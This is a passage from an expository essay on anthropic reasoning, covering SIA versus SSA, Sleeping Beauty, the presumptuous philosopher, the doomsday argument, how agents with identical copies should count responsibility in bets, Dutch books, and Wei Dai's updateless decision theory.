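Neal acknowledged that his rule fails in an infinite universe and recommended ignoring the problem for now. He estimated that a human brain could hold about 10 to the power 30 billion different sets of memories, while the observable universe has probably contained at most 10⁴² observers. He doubted that conclusions about our own surroundings could depend on whether the universe is infinite or only extremely large, and suspected that the infinity might disappear once physicists understood the theory better.

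That may be a reasonable policy for a working scientist, but it can't answer Dai's question, which assumes that the copies exist. It is also harder for an AI to rely on than for a person. Neal noted that Beauty's two awakenings would differ in small ways, such as which direction a fly crawls on the wall, and his rule relies on such differences. An operator can remove them when the observer is a program. Barlow mentioned that with AI observers the cells could be virtual, the observations tightly controlled and the memories completely erased. If 100 identical copies of an AI each receive a printout, and exactly one printout is wrong, some copy is certain to see a 0 whatever X is. Neal's rule would then leave the AI's probability at 0.5, even without a multiverse.

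### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's. Suppose two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but there are ten trillion intelligent species on theory A and ten on theory B. A philosopher who accepts SIA will be a trillion times as confident in A as in B without doing any experiment. If physicists then run an experiment that seems to refute A, the philosopher will conclude that they made a mistake or committed fraud, since the chance of that is much greater than one in a trillion. Barlow noted that, with some plausible extensions, this reasoning leads to certainty that the universe is infinite before anyone makes an observation.

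Neal's version of the problem is closer to Dai's, because the uncertainty is about a calculation. An astronomer uses Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy contains about a thousand Earth-like planets. She thinks there is about a 9% chance that Einstein's theory would give a different answer, so she redoes the calculation with it and gets a billion. Allowing for a 10% chance that she made a mistake, she should now consider the two answers about equally likely. SIA and Neal's rule both multiply the odds in favour of the larger answer by a million, which makes her practically certain of a calculation she hasn't checked. An AI that reasoned like this would trust its own arithmetic more whenever the result implied a larger population.

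Neal defended SIA in cases where the theories differ only in how densely observers fill the same universe. The astronomer Marochnik had proposed that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose that region is a tenth of the galaxy, the rival theory is that such planets form everywhere, and the two theories start at even odds. SIA first cuts the odds for Marochnik's theory to 1 to 10, because it implies a tenth as many observers. If we then find that the Sun is inside the region, the odds return to even, because this was certain on Marochnik's theory and had a 1 in 10 chance on the other. Under SSA, with all intelligent observers as the reference class, the same discovery leaves Marochnik's theory ten times as likely as its rival. Neal compared the discovery to finding a fish in an acidic lake, which is no reason to think the species lives only in acidic lakes. To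 find out, a biologist would have to look in another kind of lake.

He also argued that the boost is smaller in practice than it seems. Many factors could make observers common, so the boost is spread among them. And if civilisations are too common, they interfere with one another and prevent people like us from existing. In his model, the estimate for one such factor rises from 0.111 to 0.137 if civilisations never interact, and stays at 0.111 if they interact a lot.

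Neither reply helps much when the theories differ in the size of the universe. Neal conceded that most people find a trillion-to-one preference for the larger universe unreasonable, but argued that nobody has a sound basis for prior credences about the universe's size, so there is no clear standard for calling the result wrong. The physicist Ken Olum had suggested giving large universes proportionally lower priors, which would cancel the effect exactly, but Neal found this contrived. An AI has to start from some prior, and under SIA the size of the population will outweigh almost any prior a designer is likely to choose.

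### The doomsday argument and the reference class

SSA has the opposite problem. Suppose humanity will either die out after 100 billion people have lived or spread through the galaxy and reach 100 trillion, and the two seem equally likely. Under SSA, someone who is roughly the 60 billionth human had a 1 in 100 billion chance of having that birth rank in the first case and a 1 in 100 trillion chance in the second. Taking this into account lowers their credence in a galactic future from 50% to about 0.1%. The philosopher John Leslie, who credited the argument to the physicist Brandon Carter, accepted the conclusion.

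SIA cancels the argument, because it first multiplies the weight of the populous future by 1,000. Neal thought the argument was absurd on its own terms. He imagined a mountain village of 100 people who learn that theirs is the highest in the world and can't tell whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By the same reasoning, they should consider the larger figure about a thousand times less likely because they live so high up.

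Neal's main objection was to the reference class. The result depends on whether the class includes extinct human species, great apes, or descendants with computers in their brains, and nothing in the argument determines this. Bostrom compared the choice to that of a prior, which many statisticians accept as partly subjective. Neal replied that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas deciding who counts as one of us is at most an ethical judgement and shouldn't affect anyone's forecast of space travel.

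The same problem affects the 0.99 that SSA gave in the example with unequal numbers of laboratories. That figure depends on a reference class of everyone who sees a printout. If the class also includes ten million people who never see one, an agent that sees a 0 is one of 99 in about ten million if X is 0, and one of 1,000 in about ten million if X is 1. SSA then gives about 0.09, the same as SIA. If the class includes only agents that see a 0, every member sees a 0 whether X is 0 or 1, so the credence stays at 0.5. An AI that uses SSA could reach any of these three answers, depending on whether its designers included everyone, only readers of printouts, or only its exact copies in the reference class.

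### How physicists treat the problem

Cosmologists need an answer to test their theories, and they disagree about it too. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argued that scientists are not justified in assuming that they are typical observers. They imagined a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber humans. It would be absurd to reject the theory merely because it makes humans unusual. Nobody picked us at random from the inhabitants of the solar system, and Hartle and Srednicki used the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as if someone had.

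Hartle and Srednicki held that all we know is that our data occur at least once. They illustrated this with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue, and each with some chance of containing an observer. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only some are. If observers are so rare that there is probably at most one, seeing red favours the all-red theory. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, of which only ten are red on the second theory. A rare observer who sees red should then be about 99% confident in the all-red theory. But if each cycle has an even chance of containing an observer, someone almost certainly sees red on both theories, so the observation barely favours the all-red theory. Neal's rule gives the same result in a large world, but Hartle and Srednicki accepted it as a consequence of what we know.

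Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, replied that scientists have never restricted themselves to what is certain. Suppose one urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black ones, and another holds 8 white and 2 black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball from it. The textbook probability that it is the mostly black urn is now 1/5. Someone who used only what is certain, that the urn contained at least one white ball, would stay at 1/2.

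Azhar and colleagues also answered the charge of a selection fallacy, using a case that an AI could face. Someone makes five identical clones of a sleeping person, destroys the original and puts the clones in rooms numbered 1 to 5 in order of creation. Each clone also gets a second number from 1 to 5, assigned by a random shuffle. Everyone would agree that a clone should give each possible second number a probability of 1/5. Nobody shuffled the room numbers, but if the cloning were repeated 100 times and each clone kept a record of both numbers, the clones couldn't tell which record came from the shuffle, even by pooling all their data. Azhar and colleagues concluded that a clone should also give each possible room number a probability of 1/5.

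This argument seems strong, although it supports equal credences only among copies in a world whose contents are given. Hartle and Srednicki were right that nothing in the physics picks out one copy as "me". But an agent that therefore declines to assign any probabilities can't learn from its instruments in a large world, which is a serious drawback of avoiding an assumption. In a later paper, they proposed testing each theory together with an explicit assumption about which copy we are. Azhar and colleagues objected that this is too permissive. A physicist could rescue almost any theory by assuming that we are in one of the rare places where the observations happen to fit it.

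Their own method separates "third-person" probabilities, for what the universe contains, from "first-person" probabilities, for what a particular observer will experience. To calculate a first-person probability, an observer reasons as if chosen at random from all observers in the same subjective state, across a long list of universes generated by the theory. Suppose a theory gives a probability of 1/3 to a universe with one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack, and 2/3 to a universe with two, only one of whom is about to have a heart attack. The first-person probability of a heart attack is then 3/5. Choosing a universe first and then an observer within it, as under SSA, gives 2/3.

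Weighting universes by their number of observers resembles the self-indication assumption (SIA), and it gives the same credence of 1/3 in heads for Sleeping Beauty. Azhar and colleagues deny that this commits them to SIA, because they weight only the possible universes within one theory. They don't raise a theory's prior credence for predicting more observers, so they avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem.

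Under this distinction, the credence that X is 0, for an agent that saw a 0 on the printout, oddly depends on what fixed X. If a single quantum event early in the universe's history fixed X, one theory would include possible universes with each value, and the agent's credence would be 0.09. If X is a digit of pi, no theory can give both values a chance, so "X is 0" and "X is 1" have to be rival theories, and the same evidence would lead to a credence of 0.99. A designer who adopted this method would need a reason to treat ignorance of mathematics so differently from ignorance of physics.

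The method also runs into difficulty with some cosmological theories, in which random fluctuations in empty space produce far more brains with a given person's exact memories than evolution does. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. If such a theory is true, a person using the method should conclude that they are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, whose memories are accidental. Azhar and colleagues recommended abandoning these theories, though they didn't claim to show that they are false. Their reason was that if one of the theories were true, nobody's reasoning would be reliable enough to do science.

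Barlow, a mathematician, asked how much of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions. He listed several principles that seem reasonable. An observer who knows which cells contain copies, but not which cell is its own, should consider each equally likely to be its own. An observer in a known cell should agree with an outside experimenter who has the same information. An observer's credences about the world should match the objective chances, given that someone exists to have those credences. Barlow proved that no assignment of probabilities can satisfy all of these principles unless the number of observers is fixed in advance. Giving up the match with objective chances leaves exactly one assignment, which gives 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty. Keeping that match allows the answer 1/2, but requires giving up agreement with the experimenter.

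He also found that the two assignments hardly differ in a system with many observers and many independent parts, and he thought that multiverse models typically meet these conditions. In the printout example, if a separate quantum event in each region of a large multiverse decides whether that region has 100 laboratories or 100,000, the multiverse will contain about equal numbers of both kinds of region. About 9% of all the agents that see a 0 are then in regions where the event produced a 0, and SSA and SIA both give a credence of 0.09. A digit of pi is the same in every region, so if it decides the number of laboratories instead, every region has the same number, and the gap between 0.99 and 0.09 remains however large the multiverse is.

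## How to count copies in a decision

An agent that has settled on a credence of 0.99 or 0.09 that X is 0 must still decide how much of the result to credit to its own choice before it knows how to bet. Suppose 100 identical AIs each decide whether to spend a dollar. Since they all decide alike, each could count the cost of saying yes as $100, the total they would all spend, or as $1, the amount it would spend itself.

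An agent that takes total responsibility treats its choice as deciding for all its copies, and weighs the whole result. An agent that takes divided responsibility weighs only one copy's share, which is the whole result divided by the number of copies making the choice. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute discusses both kinds of responsibility in his technical report *Anthropics: why probability isn't enough* (2012). Two agents with different credences and different views of responsibility can make all the same bets.

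The measure-based reasoner takes total responsibility, as Dai recommended in 2001 when he proposed that an agent choose as if all its instances were making the same choice.

### A trillion copies

Dai compared the two views in an August 2002 everything-list post, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists as "SIA and the presumptuous philosopher". He turned Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher into a decision problem with two candidate universes, W1 and W2. W1 contains one observer who has to make the decision. W2 consists of a trillion regions with the same history as W1, so it contains a trillion copies of that observer. Each observer can spend $1 on an experiment that would show which universe is real. Skipping the experiment and assuming that W2 is real costs nothing in W2, but in W1 the observer wastes $x trying to contact copies who don't exist.

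Suppose losses simply add up. With a credence of 1/2 in each candidate and total responsibility, the expected costs are:

Experiment: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10¹²

No experiment: 0.5 × x

SIA, which favours hypotheses with more observers, gives W1 a credence of only 1/(10¹² + 1). With that credence and divided responsibility, the expected costs are:

Experiment: 1

No experiment: x / (10¹² + 1)

Both calculations recommend the experiment when x is more than a trillion and one. The other two combinations give very different thresholds.

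| | Total responsibility | Divided responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of 1/2 in W1 | 10¹² + 1 | 2 |
| SIA credence in W1 | 10²⁴ + 1 | 10¹² + 1 |

The threshold of 10²⁴ + 1 comes from counting the trillion copies twice, the mistake Dai warned about six months later in the printout case. The threshold of 2 comes from not counting them at all, which may be right for someone who cares only about their own dollar and accepts SSA.

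Dai asked what credence an observer who weighs only their own dollar would need to reach the same decision as an observer who takes total responsibility. The answer depends on how bad it is for a trillion copies to lose a dollar each. If it is a trillion times as bad as one person losing a dollar, the first observer needs the SIA credence. If it is no worse, because the copies are identical, they need a credence of 1/2. If it is a million times as bad, their credence in W1 has to be 1 in 1,000,001. Dai thought people could reasonably disagree about the value of identical copies, so he didn't conclude that SIA is correct. He suggested that the credence itself was a value judgement, though he found this somewhat unsatisfactory.

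He may have conceded too much. The credence changes only because each observer weighs their own dollar. If each one weighs an equal share of the total harm, the SIA credence gives the right threshold whatever the total is. When the harm in W2 is a million times that of one lost dollar, each of the trillion copies is responsible for a millionth of a dollar's worth, and both methods give a threshold of 1,000,001. The disagreement about copies is then entirely about utilities, which seems better than having it about credences. But the choice is partly a matter of convention because, as Dai had noted two days before, an agent can raise the probability of being a certain observer, lower the utility of that observer's outcome to match, and leave every expected utility unchanged.

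Counting copies this way also raises an old moral problem about adding up small benefits. Dai returned to the subject in a 2009 post, *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, and one reader noted in the discussion that someone who accepts SIA and maximises utility may have to accept a 50% chance of killing someone to save $1. Suppose an act kills one person if W1 is real and saves each copy $1 if W2 is real. An observer who accepts SIA is almost certain of being in W2, and so goes ahead. An observer who takes total responsibility weighs an even chance of a death against an even chance of saving a trillion dollars, and probably does the same. This isn't a clear objection to SIA, because the many people who would object to the act might object just as much if the dollars went to a trillion unrelated strangers.

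### The ten-sided die

Each observer in the trillion-copy case bears their own losses. In the guessing game from *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, the copies jointly affect a single outcome. A mad scientist has uploaded a prisoner's mind to a computer, destroying the brain. The prisoner cannot escape, but the scientist will support the prisoner's spouse and children if the prisoner wins a game. He rolls a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of the prisoner. He then asks the prisoner and any duplicates to guess whether the die landed on 0. The simulations are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

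If there is one universe for each side of the die, 91 copies are in the universe where the die shows 0 and nine are in the others. A prisoner who reasons as a random member of this group has a credence of 0.91 that the die shows 0. But answering "not 0" supports the family in nine universes, while answering "0" supports it in only one, so Dai would answer "not 0".

The credence leads to the wrong choice here only if each copy takes credit for supporting the whole family. With divided responsibility, each of the 91 copies gets 1/91 of the credit, so answering "0" is worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 and answering "not 0" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. The ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of "not 0", as in Dai's count of universes.

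Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, replied that the example is asymmetric because the scientist copies the prisoner but not the family. If the scientist duplicated the family too, or if the prisoner wanted a reward for themselves, the answer would change. He is right, because with 91 families to support, "0" is worth 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 and "not 0" is worth 0.9, which makes "0" better by about 10 to 1. The prisoner's credences of 0.91 and 0.09 give the same ratio. This is consistent with Dai's position that an agent should look at the outcomes it cares about, since Papaioannou had changed those outcomes.

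Finney suggested a sharper version in which a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the scientist makes the duplicates after tails. Dai pointed out that guessing between "0" and "not 0" already amounted to a coin with a 90% bias. Finney also asked why the copies had to be identical. If they ran separately for a few days, they would become 91 different people, and it would be hard to deny that a prisoner is probably one of the 91. The prisoner would still ignore that probability and do what was best for the family. Finney concluded that the thought experiment was flawed, because people would make the same choice even where the credence was clearly right.

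Dai replied that he had made the copies identical to avoid the question of what the scientist does if the copies disagree. On the main point, he asked why anyone should bother with a probability they end up ignoring, when they could think directly about the measures of outcomes.

Finney was right that the example doesn't show that the credence is false. Suppose the copies diverge and the scientist picks one at random to answer for all of them. A prisoner in the group of 91 then has a 1/91 chance of being the one whose answer counts, so answering "0" is again worth 0.91 × 1/91. The prisoner can believe that the die probably shows 0, use this belief in the calculation, and still answer "not 0". When Dai reposted the argument in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, one reader similarly said that 0.91 may be correct as long as the prisoner remembers that the payment comes once per universe, not once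 per copy. Another noted that the family's credence in 0 would be 10%, and saw no contradiction in this differing from the prisoner's.

Dai's question about usefulness still applies, however, because the prisoner multiplies by 91 to get the credence and then divides by 91 to get the decision.

### Paying for someone else's benefit

In a variant of the printout case, different people pay and benefit. As before, 100 laboratories each have a printout of the digit X, and exactly one printout is wrong. Everyone who sees a 0 may pay $1, and if they do, everyone who sees a 1 receives $G. If X is 0, 99 people pay and one person benefits, for a total of G − 99. If X is 1, one person pays and 99 benefit, for a total of 99G − 1.

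An agent with a fixed credence of 1/2 and total responsibility values paying at

0.5 × (G − 99) + 0.5 × (99G − 1) = 50 × (G − 1)

and pays whenever G is more than 1. An agent that updates to 0.99 and divides each total by the number of people paying gets

0.99 × (G − 99)/99 + 0.01 × (99G − 1)/1 = G − 1

and also pays whenever G is more than 1. But if it updates and takes total responsibility, it gets

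0.99 × (G − 99) + 0.01 × (99G − 1) = 1.98G − 98.02

and pays only if G is more than about 49.5. A selfish agent that has seen a 0 never pays, since it gets nothing back.

Double counting, which made an agent accept a bad bet in the earlier example, here makes the agent refuse a good one. Suppose G = 10 and the people who see a 1 have a matching offer to pay for the benefit of those who see a 0. If everyone pays, each of the 100 people loses $1 and gains $10, so together they gain $900, whatever X is. An agent who sees a 0 might still refuse because X is very probably 0, in which case 99 people would give up $99 in total so that one person could receive $10. Those who see a 1 would refuse for the same reason, and the group would miss out on the $900.

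We can now say why the two successful methods agree. Let P(h) be the initial credence in a hypothesis *h*, D(h) the number of copies making the choice if *h* is true, and V(a, h) the total value if they all do *a*. Total responsibility with fixed credences gives

Σ P(h) × V(a, h)

Divided responsibility with credences updated in the SIA way gives

Σ [P(h) × D(h) / M] × [V(a, h) / D(h)]

where M is the sum of P(h) × D(h) over all hypotheses. D(h) cancels, and the second sum is the first divided by M, so both rank the actions in the same order. Value doesn't have to be proportional to the number of people affected, and the choice can affect people who have seen something else. In this respect the agreement is broader than the one between Dai's original agents. The drawback is that the agent has to work out V(a, h) for all its copies before it can take its share, so it has already done most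 of the measure-based calculation.

The fixed credence in this pairing is the same as the SSA credence in the case of the trillion copies, where every observer in the reference class has the same evidence and SSA leaves the credence at 1/2. The two differ in the printout case, where SSA updates to 0.99 and combining that credence with total responsibility counts the evidence twice.

### Anthropic decision theory

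Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tried to find the right decisions without choosing between SSA and SIA. He used only the probabilities that an outsider would accept, the agent's goals, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. His main example was Sleeping Beauty. At each awakening, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks what is the most she should pay for it.

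Suppose Beauty cares only about some cause and will give it all her winnings. On Sunday, before going to sleep, she can see that she will buy one coupon after heads and two after tails. At a price of x, the expected gain for her cause is

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she wants her later selves to buy at any price below £2/3. Armstrong assumed that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its goals. A person who believed that tails had a probability of 2/3 and took divided responsibility would pay the same price, but Armstrong's Beauty never needs that belief.

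The result changes if Beauty treats her awakenings as separate people and wants their average welfare to be high. The expected average is then 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x, so she pays up to £1/2, as if tails had a probability of 1/2.

In some versions of the puzzle, the experimenters create one or two people after the coin toss, so nobody exists on Sunday to make a commitment. Armstrong extended his results to these versions by assuming that the history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. For selfish agents, he needed the stronger assumption that the right decision is the same in two situations if each possible combination of the copies' decisions leads to the same utilities in both.

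Even with this assumption, selfishness is ambiguous. Suppose tails creates two identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, while heads creates only one of them, chosen with equal probability. A physically selfish Beauty never cares what happens to Snow White. Her expected gain is 0.25 × (−x) + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x, so she pays up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White after tails, but after heads she counts whichever of them exists as herself. Her expected gain is 0.5 − x, so she pays up to £1/2.

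| What the agent cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
|---|---|
| A cause outside itself | £2/3 |
| Total welfare of everyone, or of its copies | £2/3 |
| Average welfare of its copies | £1/2 |
| Itself, defined physically | £2/3 |
| Itself, defined psychologically | £1/2 |

Dai's distinction between egoists and altruists therefore doesn't determine how an agent bets, because some egoists and some altruists pay each price. The price for an agent who averages welfare also depends on whom she includes. If Beauty averages over her copies and ten other people, her limit rises to about £0.65, and with a very large population it approaches £2/3. Armstrong compared this to the reference class problem in SSA. Deciding whose welfare to average is still hard, but it is at least recognisably an ethical choice.

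These arguments apply to exact copies. For agents that differ, Armstrong used a "self-confirming linking", a belief about how the agents' decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will decide alike will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believed they would decide differently, both would defect, and the belief would be false. Under anthropic decision theory, an agent adopts such a linking with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the outsider's probabilities. In one example, each Beauty has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5p extra because she likes its colour. The Beauties can still link their decisions at any price outside a 5p range.

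Armstrong applied the theory to the presumptuous philosopher problem, with one philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. An altruist who adds up everyone's winnings should bet on the large universe at odds of up to a trillion trillion to one, because that many philosophers win if the bet succeeds. Armstrong wrote that a selfish philosopher should accept only even odds. Under his analysis of Beauty, this seems to hold only for psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher might not have existed in the small universe, and so should bet like the altruist.

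He treats the doomsday argument similarly. Suppose humanity has an even chance of ending after 100 billion people or reaching 100 trillion, and someone is offered a choice of two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity reaches 100 trillion, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. A person who wants to raise average welfare should value the second coupon about 500 times as highly, because £1 raises the average far more in a small population. They would bet as if they expected humanity to end early, even though they still think the chances are even.

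Agents with different goals can usually link their decisions in several ways, some better for one agent and some for another. Armstrong assumed that they had a fair way of dividing the gains but didn't provide one. Because of this important gap, he didn't claim that the theory was ideal for agents that aren't identical.

### Which agents lose money for certain

Philosophers have also tested these combinations by looking for a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The results depend on whether the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, Beauty considers only what her act will cause, so she treats her choice on the other day as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, she also considers what her act is evidence for, so she assumes that she makes the same choice on both days, which is close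 to taking total responsibility.

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, reviewed the best-known example, Christopher Hitchcock's from 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that gains her 15 on tails and loses her 15 on heads. At each awakening, he sells her another that gains her 10 on heads and loses her 10 on tails. If she is a "halfer", with a credence of 1/2 in heads, each bet looks fair to her, and a slightly better price would persuade her to buy. She ends up losing 5 either way, because on heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and on tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice.

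A halfer who follows evidential decision theory avoids this Dutch book. She expects to lose 20 if the coin landed tails, because she would buy the second bet twice, and to gain only 10 if it landed heads, so she declines. A thirder, whose credence in heads is 1/3, declines under causal decision theory because she considers tails twice as likely as heads. Briggs proved in 2010 that both combinations of credence and decision theory are safe from Dutch books in Sleeping Beauty and in variants where Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Both weight each outcome by its number of awakenings, the evidential halfer through the stakes and the causal thirder through the probability.

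A thirder who follows evidential decision theory counts the extra tails awakening in both the probability and the payoff. This is the double counting Dai described, and it can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose she can take a bet on Sunday that gains 30 on heads and loses 25 on tails. It is worth 2.5 to her, so she accepts. At each awakening, she can take a bet that gains 10 on tails and loses 35 on heads. She values this at 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 35, or about 1.7, and accepts. She then loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

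*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers by arguing that only those who use causal decision theory are vulnerable to Hitchcock's bets, and that this theory doesn't suit the problem because it lets Beauty imagine that her other self might choose differently. But evidential decision theory has its own difficulty when the copies have different information. In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can take a bet that gains 22 if the second coin makes Tuesday's room grey and loses 20 otherwise. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that gains 9 if the second coin made Tuesday's room the opposite colour and loses 24 if it made it grey.

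Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should agree that these are equally likely, so her credence in "opposite" is 2/3. She also knows that she would face the same situation in a black room, with the colours reversed, so if she accepts now she presumably accepts there too. She therefore values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and takes the bet. As a result, she loses 2 whichever way the coins land. A causal decision theorist calculates 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines.

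Beauty's mistake is to count the gains from accepting in black rooms while leaving out the world where accepting would make her lose. That world has a black room followed by a grey one, and she ruled it out when she saw white. She can correct this by dividing her gains between both linked awakenings, or by returning to her initial credences, which give the policy of accepting an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. This could matter a great deal for an AI whose copies have slightly different inputs. It must count every copy whose choice is linked to its own, including copies that have seen something else.

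How much a sure loss matters also depends on what the copies care about. Armstrong argued that these Dutch books assume Beauty's awakenings value one another's money. Copies in separate branches of a multiverse don't share a bank account, and if they are selfish, a loss to the group may not be a loss by any one copy's standards.

### Where the methods come apart

Causal decision theory differs slightly from divided responsibility, although both kept Beauty safe in these examples. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proved that a causal thirder always maximises her expected payout in "additive" games, where each decision adds its own amount to the total and doesn't change how often she wakes or what she learns. A causal halfer sometimes fails to do so in these games, and the thirder can also fail in games that aren't additive.

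In Conitzer's example, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. Suppose she believes that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now then raises her payout from $200 to $300 if both are Left, and from nothing to $100 if both are Right. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right on all three days and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have earned $200. The lower payout can't come from her credences, since the example has no coin toss and everyone agrees that each of the three days is equally likely. An agent that takes either total or divided responsibility compares $200 with $100 and presses Left.

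The same problem undermines an argument against thirders. In a game devised by James Shaw, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails. Always pressing Left earns $400 after heads and $100 after tails, and always pressing Right earns $200 either way. The payouts for mixed choices are set so that a causal thirder gains by pressing Right whatever she does on the other days. She therefore gets $200, less than the $250 expected from always pressing Left. Shaw took this as evidence against thirding. But a thirder who takes divided responsibility values Left at 1/5 × 400 + 4/5 × 100/4 = 100 and Right at 80, so she correctly chooses Left. Conitzer showed that in a modified version of his own game, a player with clearly wrong credences earns more than one with the right ones. Payouts are therefore poor evidence about credences unless the game is additive.

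*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies these pairings in games where a player forgets earlier moves. It compares causal decision theory paired with generalised thirding to evidential decision theory paired with generalised "double halving", where Beauty keeps a credence of 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday. The two pairings have the same equilibria (strategies that the player has no reason to depart from) if the player never faces two indistinguishable decisions in one game. This is limited reassurance for an agent with copies, whose difficulty arises because the same decision occurs many times.

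Dividing responsibility can go wrong if the choice affects how many copies make it. For example, a forgetful driver's route has two identical junctions. Leaving at the first is worth 80, and driving past both is worth 100. Driving on is better, but it requires making the same decision twice, so each decision gets credit for only 50. That is less than 80, so the driver leaves at the first junction. In the general formula, M now depends on the action and no longer cancels. An AI that can copy itself would often face this problem, and dividing by the number of copies would give it a reason to avoid plans that involve many of them. The division is also meaningless with infinitely many copies, unless the agent uses measures instead of numbers. Armstrong noted that his own theory still works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded or the agent has finitely many options.

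Updating with divided responsibility still fails when some hypotheses imply that nobody has the agent's evidence. In the payment example, it recommends paying whenever G is more than 1, even if the computer errs in only one branch in a trillion. But if the computer never errs, an updating agent that sees a 0 knows that X is 0 and that nobody anywhere has seen a 1, so it refuses to pay any amount. An agent with a fixed credence still pays, for the sake of people who would have seen a 1 if the digit had been different. Which agent is right depends on whether an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it saw the printout. Counting copies more carefully can't settle this, because the people who would have seen a 1 don't exist.

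## Whether to update or to follow a policy chosen in advance

Dai's measure-based reasoner follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing the printout. In August 2009, Dai generalized this approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory* into a procedure later called updateless decision theory (UDT).

### From fixed credences to whole policies

The 2009 theory treats each possible world as a program and the agent as code that some of these programs run. The code takes all the agent's memories and sensory data as input and returns a decision as output. The agent chooses an output by working out how the world-programs would run if it returned each possible output for that input. Unlike the 2003 method, the theory does not use the agent's own measure.

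Some worlds never give the agent this input and don't depend on its output in any other way. They turn out the same whatever it decides, so it can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero.

In ordinary cases, following a policy chosen in advance has the same effect as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The agent gives a probability of red before each draw, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. A Bayesian says 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. A UDT agent gives equal weight to all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out, and never changes those weights. But its answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. The next ball is also red in 4/9 of those, so the UDT agent says 4/9 too. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, called maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating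 "just an approximation of UDT that works in most situations".

His first version, UDT1, chooses an output only for the input that has arrived, which is too narrow for some problems. Suppose someone copies an agent, gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B without talking to the other. *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* sets the payoffs at $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The best output for the input "1" depends on what the other copy does with "2". Neither letter is better in itself, so both copies could easily choose A.

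UDT1.1 chooses a complete policy, which specifies an output for every possible input. Of the four policies here, "A on 1, B on 2" and its reverse each earn $20 in total, and the other two earn nothing. Because the copies run the same program, any fixed rule for breaking the tie leads them to the same policy, and each copy then gives the output that policy specifies for its own number.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally. Slightly simplified, UDT1.1 works like this:

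1. Give every world *w* that might be real a prior probability P(w).
2. List the available policies. A policy *f* gives an output f(i) for every input *i*.
3. For each world and policy, work out U(w, f), the value of what happens in *w* if the agent's code follows *f* everywhere. This includes what happens because someone predicted the code's behaviour.
4. Choose the policy with the highest total Σ P(w) × U(w, f).
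5. When an input arrives, return the output that the policy gives for it, and leave P(w) alone.

The first four steps don't use the input, so the agent needs to do them only once. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong describes his theory of the same name as the version of UDT for problems about copies.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, is slightly older than the theory. *Timeline of decision theory* dates its publication to 19 March 2009. A completely honest being called Omega, who can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns this after the coin has landed tails.

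Nothing good will now happen to the agent if it pays. But a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

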